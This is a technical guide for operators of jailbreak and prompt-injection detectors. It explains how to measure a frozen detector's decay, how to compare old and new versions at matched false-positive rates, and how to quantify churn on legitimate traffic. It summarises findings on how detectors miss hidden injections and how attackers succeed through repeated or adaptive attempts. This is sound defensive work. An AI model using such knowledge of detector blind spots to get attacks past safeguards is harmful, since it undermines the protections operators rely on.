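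Biswas's main experiment shows why an operator shouldn't apply a decay rate for jailbreaks to injections. He set the thresholds of three released detectors to give a 1% false-positive rate on simple standalone prompts, then kept them fixed while he changed the kind of attack. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, 53% to 84% of direct injections, and 69% to 97% of instructions that were hidden in emails and tables and redirected the model without asking for anything harmful. The false-positive rate also rose, to between 2.7% and 39.7% on ordinary emails and tables. No time passed between the tests, so age explains none of these differences. But an operator that adds document processing to a chat service could see its miss rate jump within a week, even if neither the detector nor the attackers' techniques had changed.

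Nearly all the missed attacks in that experiment scored close to zero. Biswas treats this as a sign that the detectors are confidently wrong, but it is partly a result of the thresholds. These were all 0.028 or lower, and any missed attack had to score below them. Either way, an operator who reviews only borderline scores, say from 0.3 to 0.7, would find none of these attacks.

Evidence on agents is growing, but most of it covers a single point in time. *SoK* counts 116 distinct jailbreak attacks in literature up to August 2026, including attacks on agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes 2,679 successful injections from a public competition, covering 41 behaviours by agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Neither gives a frozen detector's miss rate month by month, so there is no injection equivalent of the rise from 0.2% to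 5.5%. An operator whose pinned version predates the competition set can still use the set to test that version on attacks it can't have learned from. The organisers have published some of the attacks on open-weight models and will run evaluations on the full set on request.

### Estimating decay from confirmed attacks

An operator can make its own version of the JailbreaksOverTime measurement by collecting confirmed attacks, sorting them by the date each first appeared, running the pinned detector on all of them, and plotting the miss rate against the version's age at that date. Malware researchers use the same method. *AsmRAG* (2026) divides malware samples into four groups by the date they were first seen, and an established detector's score falls from 0.948 on the oldest group to 0.905 on the newest.

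Collecting the attacks is the hardest part. The measured miss rate will necessarily be zero if they all come from the detector's own flags, and far too high if they all come from incident investigations. Random checks of unflagged traffic avoid both problems but find almost no attacks. At a 4.2% miss rate, the invented service lets through 42 attacks a day among roughly 998,000 unflagged requests, or about one in 24,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those requests at random would have a 4% chance of finding even one attack.

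A signal that doesn't depend on the detector can narrow the search. To clean the WildChat data, Piet and colleagues generated a reply to every prompt, used a moderation tool to pick out harmful replies, and read the 1,200 prompts that produced them. Of these, 54 were jailbreaks, about one in 22. This method can miss an injection that makes an agent forward a private file, because the reply may contain nothing offensive. For agents, unexpected tool calls are a better signal. User reports, red-team exercises and a second detector can add cases, and the operator should record the source of each one to check whether the result depends on a single source.

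The operator should date each attack by its first appearance anywhere, not by the date of the particular request. A prompt that puts a new harmful request into an old template therefore gets the template's date. If near-copies of old attacks count as new, they can make a detector look better than it is. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a score of 100% on a random test split in which 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The operator also has to test with the threshold and text preparation it uses in production. If the supplier doesn't disclose when the training data ended, the operator can start from the release date, though the detector may already be some months behind by then.

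A plot by first appearance shows how the detector does on attacks of each age, but a day's traffic mixes old attacks with new ones. To get misses per day, the operator weights each group by its share of current attacks. In this invented example, the pinned version is nine months old:

| First appearance of the attack (illustration) | Attacks a day | Miss rate | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the version's release | 600 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
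| Up to 6 months after release | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 6 to 9 months after release | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 4.2% | 41.8 |

The newest attacks are a tenth of the total and cause more than half of the misses. The operator then runs the current release on the same attacks. If it misses 0.3%, or 3 a day, the old version misses 39 more attacks a day than the current one. Piet and colleagues measured the same overall miss rates, 4.2% and 0.3%, for their frozen and retrained detectors at a 0.1% false-positive rate. With their margin of 2 percentage points on the frozen detector, the extra misses could range from 19 to 59 a day. In the last month of their data, the gap was equivalent to 52 extra misses a day.

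A missed attack doesn't always succeed. When Biswas ran his indirect injections against a small open model with no other defence, about 41% worked, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. When Khodayari and colleagues tried injections from real web pages on commercial closed models, 0.6% worked. An extra 39 misses a day would lead to about 16 successful attacks a day at Biswas's rate, or about one every four days at Khodayari's. An operator should therefore test a sample of its missed attacks against its own application before deciding how much the extra misses matter.

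A small sample may not reveal a real decline in detection. If an old version misses 4.2% of recent attacks, an operator who tests only 50 has a 12% chance of seeing no misses. With 200 attacks and 8 misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, which is wide but enough to distinguish the old version from one that misses 0.3%.

The miss rate may not change smoothly over time. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) traces detection rates by publication date for 15 tools and configurations that look for malicious software packages. One tool did best on attacks from 2022, the period its training data matched, and then its detection rate collapsed. Another tool's rate swung by 68 percentage points as attacks that fitted its rules became more or less common. On an operator's own plot, a slow rise in misses suggests gradual drift, which a regular update can address.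 A sudden step is more likely to be a new kind of attack, and the operator should check whether the newest release catches it before assuming that an update will help.

A change in the mix of attacks can raise a detector's overall miss rate and be mistaken for ageing. One of Biswas's detectors missed 1% of jailbreaks and 69% of hidden instructions. If hidden instructions grew from 1% to 5% of attacks and the rest were jailbreaks, its overall miss rate would rise from 1.7% to 4.4%, even though it still missed the same share of each type. Plotting the miss rate for each type separately avoids this mistake.

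Some detectors classify the main model's internal activity instead of the text, so updating that model can also disturb their results. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on the same kind of prompts after one such update. The operator should mark model updates on the plot.

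Sometimes the old version can still distinguish new attacks from harmless documents, and only its threshold is wrong. Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model as a detector. It missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions at its fixed threshold, yet it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document 91% of the time. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, well under Biswas's 1% target, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks within that limit, without a new version.

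An operator that checks the plot every week and acts the first time it looks bad will sometimes react to chance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) explains that an ordinary significance test assumes one look at a time fixed in advance. An operator can schedule its reviews in advance, for example once a quarter, or use a sequential test designed for continuous checking.

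## Testing whether a newer version detects more attacks

Published comparisons of successive detector versions show that a new release often catches more attacks of one kind and fewer of another. When a pinned detector starts to miss recent attacks, the operator therefore needs to run both the pinned and the newest version on the same attacks before updating.

### Successive versions on the same attacks

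*Passing the Test You Trained On* includes three pairs of successive detectors, tested on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates AI agents doing office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service agents. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. For each detector and benchmark, the study set the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts and then measured the share of injections caught:

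| Old version → new version | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard → Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 9.5% → 69.4% | 2.9% → 57.9% | 36.0% → 10.4% |
| ProtectAI v1 → v2 | 0.7% → 0.5% | 23.3% → 10.1% | 0.4% → 0.7% |
| Sentinel → Sentinel v2 | 61.1% → 20.8% | 21.9% → 68.7% | 4.6% → 20.2% |

Prompt Guard 2 is a large improvement for agents like these, but it does worse than the first version on BIPIA, partly because it misses more injected instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. It caught at most 20% of these, down from 39%.

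The mix of attacks determines which version catches more overall. Suppose half of the invented service's 1,000 daily attacks resemble AgentDojo's and half resemble BIPIA's. Moving to Prompt Guard 2 would raise the number caught from about 228 to 399. If 800 resembled BIPIA's and 200 resembled AgentDojo's, the number would fall from about 307 to 222. The two versions would catch the same number if about 70% of attacks resembled BIPIA's.

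*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports another test of the two ProtectAI detectors, both run at their default threshold on synthetic prompts. Accuracy rose from 78.9% with v1 to 93.6% with v2. Version 2 caught 99.4% of attacks that split an instruction into pieces, compared with 60.6% for v1. It also made fewer mistakes on two of the five kinds of harmless prompt and the same number on the other three. But on 60 injections written by people, v1 caught 25 and v2 caught 22. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the improvement carries over to human attackers.

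Meta's Llama Guard models, which screen for harmful content more broadly, show similar trade-offs. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 4-12B on 4,417 prompt injections. The newer model caught 66% of the English versions, down from 71%, and 53% of the Russian translations, down from 60%. It did better on harmful Russian requests disguised by changes such as swapped characters, missing 16% instead of 38%, but it also flagged 24% of the harmless requests disguised the same way, up from 8%.

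### Why a new version can lose detection

Some releases are meant to reduce false alarms, as Google's October revision of Model Armor v4 was, and a detector that flags less text will usually miss more attacks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports results for the first two Llama Guard models on 724 attacks and 16,573 harmless prompts. Precision rose from 77% to 81%, but the detection rate fell from 85% to 67%. The newer model raised roughly 70 fewer false alarms and missed about 130 more attacks.

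A loss of this kind may disappear when both versions have the same false-positive rate. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested detectors on legal contracts with planted instructions. At the default threshold, the first Prompt Guard flagged five of nine attack texts when tested on the texts alone, and version 2 flagged two. Version 2 also flagged far fewer clean contracts. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on a public collection of contracts, the two caught almost the same share of attacks, 23.5% and 23.9%. An operator who compared only the default settings might have kept the old version when lowering the new one's threshold would have been enough.

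Training on new attacks can also weaken detection of old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes it in a related field, detecting attacks on network infrastructure. A detector that kept learning from new attacks lost accuracy when an earlier attack reappeared, regardless of how long that attack had been absent.

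Suppliers can avoid much of this loss. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) kept a small detector's original parameters fixed and trained a small number of added ones on new kinds of jailbreak. After training on each of ten kinds separately, it measured the detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate, on 954 of the ordinary safe and unsafe prompts the detector already handled. F1 changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. A commercial detector may go through many such rounds of training, however, and each measurement covered only one. Suppliers rarely describe their training in this detail, so operators need to run their own tests for forgetting.

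Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, give an unusually full record of one detector's development. They scored several versions on the same 50 synthetic prompts:

| GuardNet version | Main change | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| v3 | More training data, with a cap on each source | 0.87 |
| v4 | Four more datasets rich in attacks | 0.74 |
| v8 | Harmless prompts that resemble attacks | 0.84 |
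| v9 | Equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts | 0.81 |
| Final | v3, v9 and a third model combined | 0.92 |

Version 4 had more attack data than version 3 but scored lower. Version 5 is missing from the table because the developers didn't run it on these prompts. On another measure, its F1 fell by about 0.16 after they removed datasets with restrictive licences, and longer training recovered only 0.02. In version 9, precision rose by 0.03 but the detection rate fell by 0.41, mostly because it missed subtle attacks. It still caught every jailbreak in the 50-prompt set, so a supplier that tested only jailbreaks could have released it as an improvement.

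With 50 prompts, a few decisions can change how the versions rank. Neves and colleagues also chose each version's best threshold on the test prompts, which inflates all the scores. On JBB-Behaviors, a public set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, v3 scored 0.667 and the final version 0.714. A detector that flagged every request would also score 0.667, so most of the apparent progress on the 50 prompts is missing on this test.

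### High scores on public prompts

A supplier may cite better benchmark scores for a new release, but they mean little if the training data included the benchmark's prompts or similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers in November 2025 on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The margin of error on the new prompts is ±8.2 points, so Granite's drop could be due to chance.

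Those figures measure accuracy rather than detection rates, and the two sets have different mixes of attacks and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. But this difference doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Based on Young's totals, it must have caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. Granite caught about half of the attacks in each set, so its small drop in accuracy reflects consistently low detection.

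Young also tested a later IBM model, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. It scored 84.8% on public prompts, far above its predecessor's 56.2%, but 46.9% on the new ones, slightly below its predecessor's 49.7%. An operator who saw only the public scores would have expected a much better detector. The later model is larger, and some of its gain may come from clearer output, because the earlier model sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it.

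Young's prompts were unpublished, but they weren't attacks that had appeared after the classifiers' release, so the results don't measure whether detection declines as new attacks appear. About half of the prompts present a request as corporate work or research, while many of the public ones are openly harmful. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want to allow. The drop could come from unfamiliar framing or debatable labels as well as from training on the public prompts, and Young acknowledges that the study can't prove the classifiers were trained on them.

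*Passing the Test You Trained On* found direct evidence of overlap for one detector, PIGuard, whose published training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections and 2.1% of AgentDojo's. The 95.1% excludes the attack texts PIGuard trained on, and including them would raise it only to 97.9%. So removing exact copies from a benchmark is not enough, because a detector can also benefit from training on the same kind of document.

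A low score on an unfamiliar benchmark can also mislead, because the benchmark may test for something the detector wasn't built to detect. Neves and colleagues report that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 on their 50 prompts and an F1 of zero on JBB-Behaviors, which they interpret as memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors contains harmful requests, and ProtectAI v2 detects injections, so it would also score zero if it correctly ignored harmful requests without an injection.

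### Building the attack test

An operator can build a more reliable test from old attacks, recent attacks sorted by date, and private prompts. The operator should record the type of each attack and compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate.

Old attacks are included in the test to show whether the new version misses attacks that the old version caught. They should cover every type that still appears in traffic or that would cause serious harm if it returned. As in the decay estimate, they should come from several sources, because using only attacks that the old version flagged would favour that version, and using only attacks it missed would favour the new one. If the new version catches all of 300 old attacks that the old version caught, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such attacks.

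The operator can test the new version on the same dated collection of recent attacks that it used to estimate the old version's decay. It should separate attacks that first appeared before the new version's release from those that appeared later, because the supplier may have trained on the earlier ones. Few later attacks will exist in the first weeks after a release, so the operator should add new ones as they appear and repeat the test.

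Test prompts have to stay private so that detectors aren't trained on them. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 injection attempts and 156 model replies before they developed their detector, and used them only once, after the model was final. They also searched their training data for copies of their other test prompts and found that it overlapped with at least 27.1% of their main Russian injection test, which makes the 99.9% detection rate they report on that test less reliable. Published prompts become less useful over time because any supplier can train on them, including the nine test sets that Ming and colleagues released for the new threats they describe. An operator testing a hosted detector should also check whether the provider keeps the prompts it receives.

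Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench shows why results need to be separate for each type. Its main corpus has 35,000 prompts, with all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. Five further sets contain:

- 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks
- 405 attacks disguised by changes to their characters
- 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming
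- 1,998 prompts in unusual formats
- 2,297 prompts chosen to balance six types of attack

Of the seven detectors that Shire and Kim tested, the best on ordinary prompts had an F1 of 0.988. It caught 98.7% of the disguised attacks, but its training data included the same kinds of disguise. It also flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of those harmless prompts. A smaller detector caught at least 99% of attacks in medicine, law and finance, but only 43.5% in programming. Prompt Guard 2, at its default setting, caught 36.9% of ordinary attacks and 32.4% of disguised ones.

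PIDS-Bench compares different detectors, but its files are fixed, so an operator can also run two versions of one detector on the same prompts. An attack's topic may matter as much as its type. When Heimann and colleagues changed the topic of their planted instructions from service levels to confidentiality, three detectors' ability to distinguish attacked contracts from clean ones changed substantially. An operator should therefore write each private attack on several topics its users discuss.

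For each attack type, the test also needs harmless prompts in the same form. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, adding 24 attacks to the training data raised detection of encoded attacks in unfamiliar formats from 23% to 96%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the detector correctly allowed fell from 92% to 9%. The detector had largely learned to flag encoded text, and a test with only attacks would have missed this.

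To equalise the false-positive rates, the operator runs both versions on the same sample of legitimate traffic and finds the threshold at which each flags the target share, such as 1%. It then runs both versions on the attacks at those thresholds. A low target requires a larger sample. With 10,000 legitimate prompts, a 0.1% target leaves only 10 flags to set each threshold, compared with 100 for a 1% target, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The new version should also be tested at the threshold the operator intends to use. Some services, such as Oracle's, return only a yes or no, so the operator can't equalise the rates and has to weigh any gain in detection against the change in false alarms.

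In this invented example, both versions have a 1% false-positive rate:

| Group (illustration) | Attacks | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 300 | 294 | 285 |
| Recent, from before the new release | 200 | 184 | 196 |
| Recent, from after the new release | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| Private prompts | 100 | 71 | 70 |
| Total | 660 | 603 | 606 |

The totals are almost equal, but the new version misses more old attacks and gains mainly on recent ones that its supplier could have trained on. Suppose 600 of the service's 1,000 daily attacks are old and 400 are recent. The new version would miss 18 more old attacks a day. If its 6-point gain held for all recent attacks, it would catch 24 more of those, for a net gain of 6. If the gain were only the 1.7 points measured on attacks from after the release, it would catch about 7 more, for a net loss of 11. That 1.7-point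 gain is a difference of one attack in 60, which could easily be chance, so the operator needs more attacks from after the release to tell whether the update helps. It should also read the old attacks that only the new version misses, since they may share one template that the supplier could fix the detector to catch.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how well each version detects existing attacks, but not how hard it is to find a new one that gets through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* treats its detection rates as upper bounds for this reason. PIDS-Bench has a similar limitation because its attackers get no feedback from the detector.

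An attacker can succeed through repetition, even without learning anything. If a detector misses 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Halving the miss rate to 1% lowers that chance only to 39%. A real attacker can also learn from each refusal, which makes success more likely.

An update can look better than it is because attackers have adjusted their prompts to the old version. Those prompts may fail against the new one at first, but the advantage will shrink as attackers adjust again. To compare the versions against attackers who adapt, an operator can ask a red team to attack both with the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and record how many attempts each success takes. Different testers should start with different versions, because what they learn from attacking the first can make the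 second look weaker.

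## Measuring how an update changes decisions on legitimate requests

A new detector version can flag fewer legitimate requests than the old one and still disrupt users, because it may flag different requests. The operator therefore has to compare the two versions' decisions on each prompt, as well as their false-positive rates.

### Churn, new blocks and releases

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) estimates churn, the probability that the old and new versions decide differently on the same request, from a sample:

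churn = prompts on which the two versions disagree / all prompts in the sample

If the application blocks everything the detector flags, an update can change the decision on a legitimate request in two ways. The request is newly blocked if the old version passed it and the new one flags it, and newly released if the old version flagged it and the new one passes it. Churn is the share of legitimate requests that are newly blocked plus the share that are newly released. The change in the false-positive rate is the newly blocked share minus the newly released share, so large changes in opposite directions can leave the rate almost the same.

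In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91% may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. On legitimate prompts, a detector's error rate is its false-positive rate. Two versions that each flag 1% of legitimate prompts could therefore flag the same prompts, or flag entirely different ones and disagree on 2%.

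A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the term for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* and argued that reducing negative flips can matter as much in practice as reducing overall error. For a jailbreak or prompt-injection detector, a negative flip is either a legitimate prompt that is newly blocked or an attack that is newly missed. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls the second kind a security regression.

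Churn also includes corrections, so an operator shouldn't aim for zero. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) warns that a new model trained to match the old one too closely learns less from new data.

Negative flips are common even in updates that clearly improve a model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports an image classifier whose error rate on its original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32% after an update. The update introduced new errors on 6.14% of the images, so it must have corrected old errors on about 9.4%.

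Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in language models. They studied five updates within model families, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a small set of programming problems, each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old model had solved, which is at least 8% in every case. A program can fail in many more ways than a yes-or-no decision, so a detector's churn may be much lower.

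Published flip rates can have different denominators. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old model got right, while Ricci and colleagues divide by all cases. The image classifier's 6.14% would be 8.2% by Sheng and Lu's definition. The choice of denominator makes little difference for a detector on legitimate traffic, because the old version correctly passes nearly all of it.

### A comparison on 100,000 prompts

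Suppose an operator runs both versions on the same 100,000 legitimate prompts:

| Illustration | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Old version passes | 500 | 98,500 | 99,000 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate falls from 1.0% to 0.9% because the new version allows 600 prompts that the old one blocked and blocks 500 that used to pass. Churn is therefore 1,100 in 100,000, or 1.1%. On the invented service, the update would remove a net 999 false alarms a day, but it would also block 4,995 requests a day that the old version would have allowed. The users who sent those requests are the most likely to notice the update.

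The operator can use McNemar's test to check whether the fall in the false-positive rate could be chance. The test ignores the 98,900 prompts on which the versions agree. If the two versions had the same underlying rate, each changed prompt would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the gap between the two counts with the gap that 1,100 coin tosses would typically produce:

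z = (600 − 500) / √(600 + 500) ≈ 3.0

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 0.3% of the time. The new version's rate is therefore very probably lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.035 to 0.165 points for the reduction. A test that treated the results as two unrelated samples would give a z of only 2.3, because it wouldn't account for both versions running on the same prompts.

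McNemar's test compares the two false-positive rates and does not measure disruption. If the new version had newly blocked 550 prompts and unblocked 550 others, z would be zero, but churn would still be 1.1%. The operator needs the count of new blocks as well as the test result.

The test also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is often untrue of real traffic. Suppose 300 of the 600 releases came from one customer's automated template. Those 300 are closer to a single changed decision, and without them there are 500 new blocks and only 300 releases. An operator can count each template once, or repeatedly draw random samples of customers, keeping each customer's prompts together, and see how much the result varies.

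### How much churn real updates cause

No one appears to have published a measurement of churn between two released versions of a jailbreak or prompt-injection detector. Suppliers and researchers usually publish average rates for each version. For example, *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) compares two versions of Addagada's own detector, which screens for injections, harmful content and financial-compliance issues. On the harmless prompts in one public safety benchmark, the false-positive rate fell from 47.4% to 44.6%. Those rates are consistent with churn anywhere from 2.8% to 92% on these prompts.

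*Watch Your Language* (2023) tested the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 as moderators of Reddit comments, using the same prompts and comments for both. Median precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83, while the median share of rule-breaking comments caught fell from 0.63 to 0.40. The newer release evidently flagged less, but these results have the same limitation, since the medians don't show how many acceptable comments it newly flagged.

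The closest measurement concerns Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores that about 99,000 prompts received before September 2020 with new scores from February 2023. At a threshold of 0.5, roughly 10% of the decisions changed, with about 10,000 prompts going from toxic to non-toxic and 232 going the other way. The update would have newly blocked 0.3% of the prompts that had passed in 2020.

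A detector operator can't use that 10% as a forecast. The dataset has equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges, so it contains far more high-scoring text than ordinary traffic. The two and a half years may also span several updates. The comparison has no human labels, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 releases were corrections and how many were toxic texts the new version missed.

The test cannot be repeated after 2026, because Jigsaw will close the service at the end of that year, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog, and they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it. Before a pinned version is retired, an operator can do the same on a smaller scale by saving that version's scores and decisions on a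 set of stored prompts.

Customer complaints, such as the Azure user's report of a prompt that a filter blocked and later passed, show that a decision changed but not how often this happens, and few people write in about a request that has started to work. But the reported prompts are useful as test cases. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) proposes a rule for malware detectors in which a customer that has made local corrections moves to a new general model only if the new model flags none of that customer's past false alarms. An operator could run the same check on every legitimate prompt that a user has reported. Passing it would show that the new version hasn't brought back known mistakes, but not how many new ones it makes.

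### Which users the changes affect

The overall false-positive rate can fall while one group's rate rises sharply. Here are the same 100,000 prompts, split into three groups:

| Group (illustration) | Prompts | Old version flags | New version flags | Newly blocked | Newly released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests in English | 80,000 | 700 | 450 | 200 | 450 |
| General requests in other languages | 15,000 | 200 | 150 | 70 | 120 |
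| A security company's requests | 5,000 | 100 | 300 | 230 | 30 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 600 |

The security company sends 5% of the prompts but receives 46% of the new blocks. Its false-positive rate triples, from 2% to 6%, while everyone else's falls. An operator who looked only at the total would adopt the update and probably soon get complaints from this customer.

An update can raise false positives much more on some legitimate requests than on others. Shire and Kim tested detectors that read the protected model's internal activity. Updating that model from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate to 1.17 times its old value on ordinary harmless prompts, but to 2.18 times on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts meant to expose excessive blocking.

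The operator should split results at least by customer, language and task. One customer's integration may send thousands of similar prompts, which can all fail together. A split by language can show that the supplier tuned the new version mainly on English. Tasks matter because harmless prompts in some fields, such as security research, often resemble attacks. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue more generally that limits on serious failures should hold within each affected group, since a system can meet them on average while one group has a much higher failure rate.

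Abbas and colleagues also define the change between versions by outcome, such as whether the system answers, declines or passes the request to a person. This is useful if the application has more than one threshold. Both versions may flag the same legitimate request, but if the update moves it from "log" to "block", the application will now block the user's request. The operator should therefore count changes in what the application does with each request.

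Splitting the data creates many small comparisons, and some will look bad by chance. If an operator tests 50 customers at the usual 5% significance level and the update has no real effect on any of them, two or three will probably show a significant difference anyway. The operator can require stronger evidence for each customer, or test a second sample from the customers that stand out. For customers with little traffic, reading the prompts whose decisions changed is often more informative than a statistical test.

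### How many prompts to test, and how to label them

The number of prompts depends on what the operator wants to establish:

| Question about legitimate prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Is the rate below 0.1%, if the test produces no flags? | 3,000 |
| Is the rate below 0.1%, if the test produces one flag? | 4,750 |
| What is a rate near 0.1%, to within 0.05 points? | 15,400 |
| What is a rate near 0.1%, to within 0.02 points? | 96,000 |
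| Do two versions differ by 0.1 points, if churn is 0.2%? | 16,000 |
| Do two versions differ by 0.1 points, if churn is 1.1%? | 86,000 |

The first four rows use 95% confidence. The last two give McNemar's test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The figure of 3,000 comes from the chance of seeing no flags in that many prompts if the true rate were 0.1%, which is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result less likely, so the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Likewise, if the update newly blocks none of 3,000 prompts, the newly blocked share is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean almost 1,000 requests a day on the invented service.

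Smaller tests support much weaker conclusions. Addagada's version 1.4 flagged none of 208 harmless prompts meant for AI agents, and the reported 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 0% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the hypothetical service would wrongly flag about 18,000 requests a day.

To estimate a rate rather than set an upper bound on it, the operator needs enough flags to count. The sample size is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m², where p is the expected rate and m is the margin of error. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.02 percentage points, this gives about 96,000 prompts, about 96 of which would be flagged. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) rounds 1.96 up to 2 and gives a simpler rule, 4 / (r² × p), where r is the margin as a fraction of the rate. In the same example, r is 0.2 and the rule gives 100,000 prompts.

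The invented service could collect 96,000 requests in less than two and a half hours, but a random sample over several weeks is better because a single morning would miss evening users, weekend traffic and monthly jobs. The sample should include requests that the old version flagged. If the operator collects only requests that the old version passed, the old version will appear to have no false alarms, and every changed decision will be a new block.

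Someone also has to decide which prompts are legitimate. Reviewers don't need to read all 100,000, because attacks are rare and most prompts pass under both versions. In the worked example, they could read every prompt that at least one version flagged, which includes 1,500 legitimate prompts and some real attacks, plus a small random sample of the rest. At one minute per prompt, the 1,500 legitimate prompts would take 25 hours.

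A disagreement between versions doesn't show which one is right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a way to label production traffic for a system that screens requests to AI agents. A stronger model labels each interaction without access to the system's decision. Independent reviewers then decide the label for cases where the model and the system disagree, and for a sample of those where they agree. The same procedure would work for two detector versions, as long as reviewers can't see which version flagged a prompt.

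Prompts that score just below the old threshold are a good place to look for new blocks. On multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu found that the old model had usually been less confident about answers that later flipped. A detector's changes may similarly concentrate near its threshold. An operator can add extra borderline prompts to find examples quickly, but should leave them out when estimating churn because they would inflate the estimate.

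### Re-setting the threshold

Some of the change in decisions may come from using the old threshold with the new version. Training teaches the classifier to score attacks higher than harmless text, but many different scales can do that equally well, so the same score can mean different things in different versions. If retraining raises every score by 0.1, the new version ranks prompts the same way as the old one, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags everything that used to score 0.4 or more. Shire and Kim's five copies of one design had very different best thresholds, and OpenAI warns customers about the same problem in its recalibration notice.

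The operator can choose a new threshold using only stored legitimate prompts. To hold the false-positive rate at 0.1% with 100,000 prompts, the operator runs the new version on all of them, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and uses the 100th-highest score as the threshold. If several prompts tie at that score, no threshold can separate them, and the operator has to accept slightly more or fewer flags.

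The stored prompts need to be free of attacks, especially when the target is low. A random sample of 100,000 requests from the invented service would contain about 100 attacks. If nearly all of them scored higher than any legitimate prompt, a threshold set at the 100th-highest score would flag almost no legitimate requests. That threshold would be far too high and would miss many weaker attacks. Reviewers can prevent this by reading the few hundred highest-scoring prompts and removing the attacks.

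The operator should then measure the false-positive rate on a second sample, because the threshold will always look accurate on the prompts used to set it. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) recommends the same step for malware detectors.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, extends this method from one threshold to the whole range of scores. At each release, the supplier runs the new model on harmless data and calculates the share that scores at or above each value. It then converts the raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. The supplier ships this conversion with the model as a file of less than 200 KB. A customer that logs requests at 0.3 and blocks them at 0.5 can keep both settings after an update, even though the raw scores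 behind them have changed.

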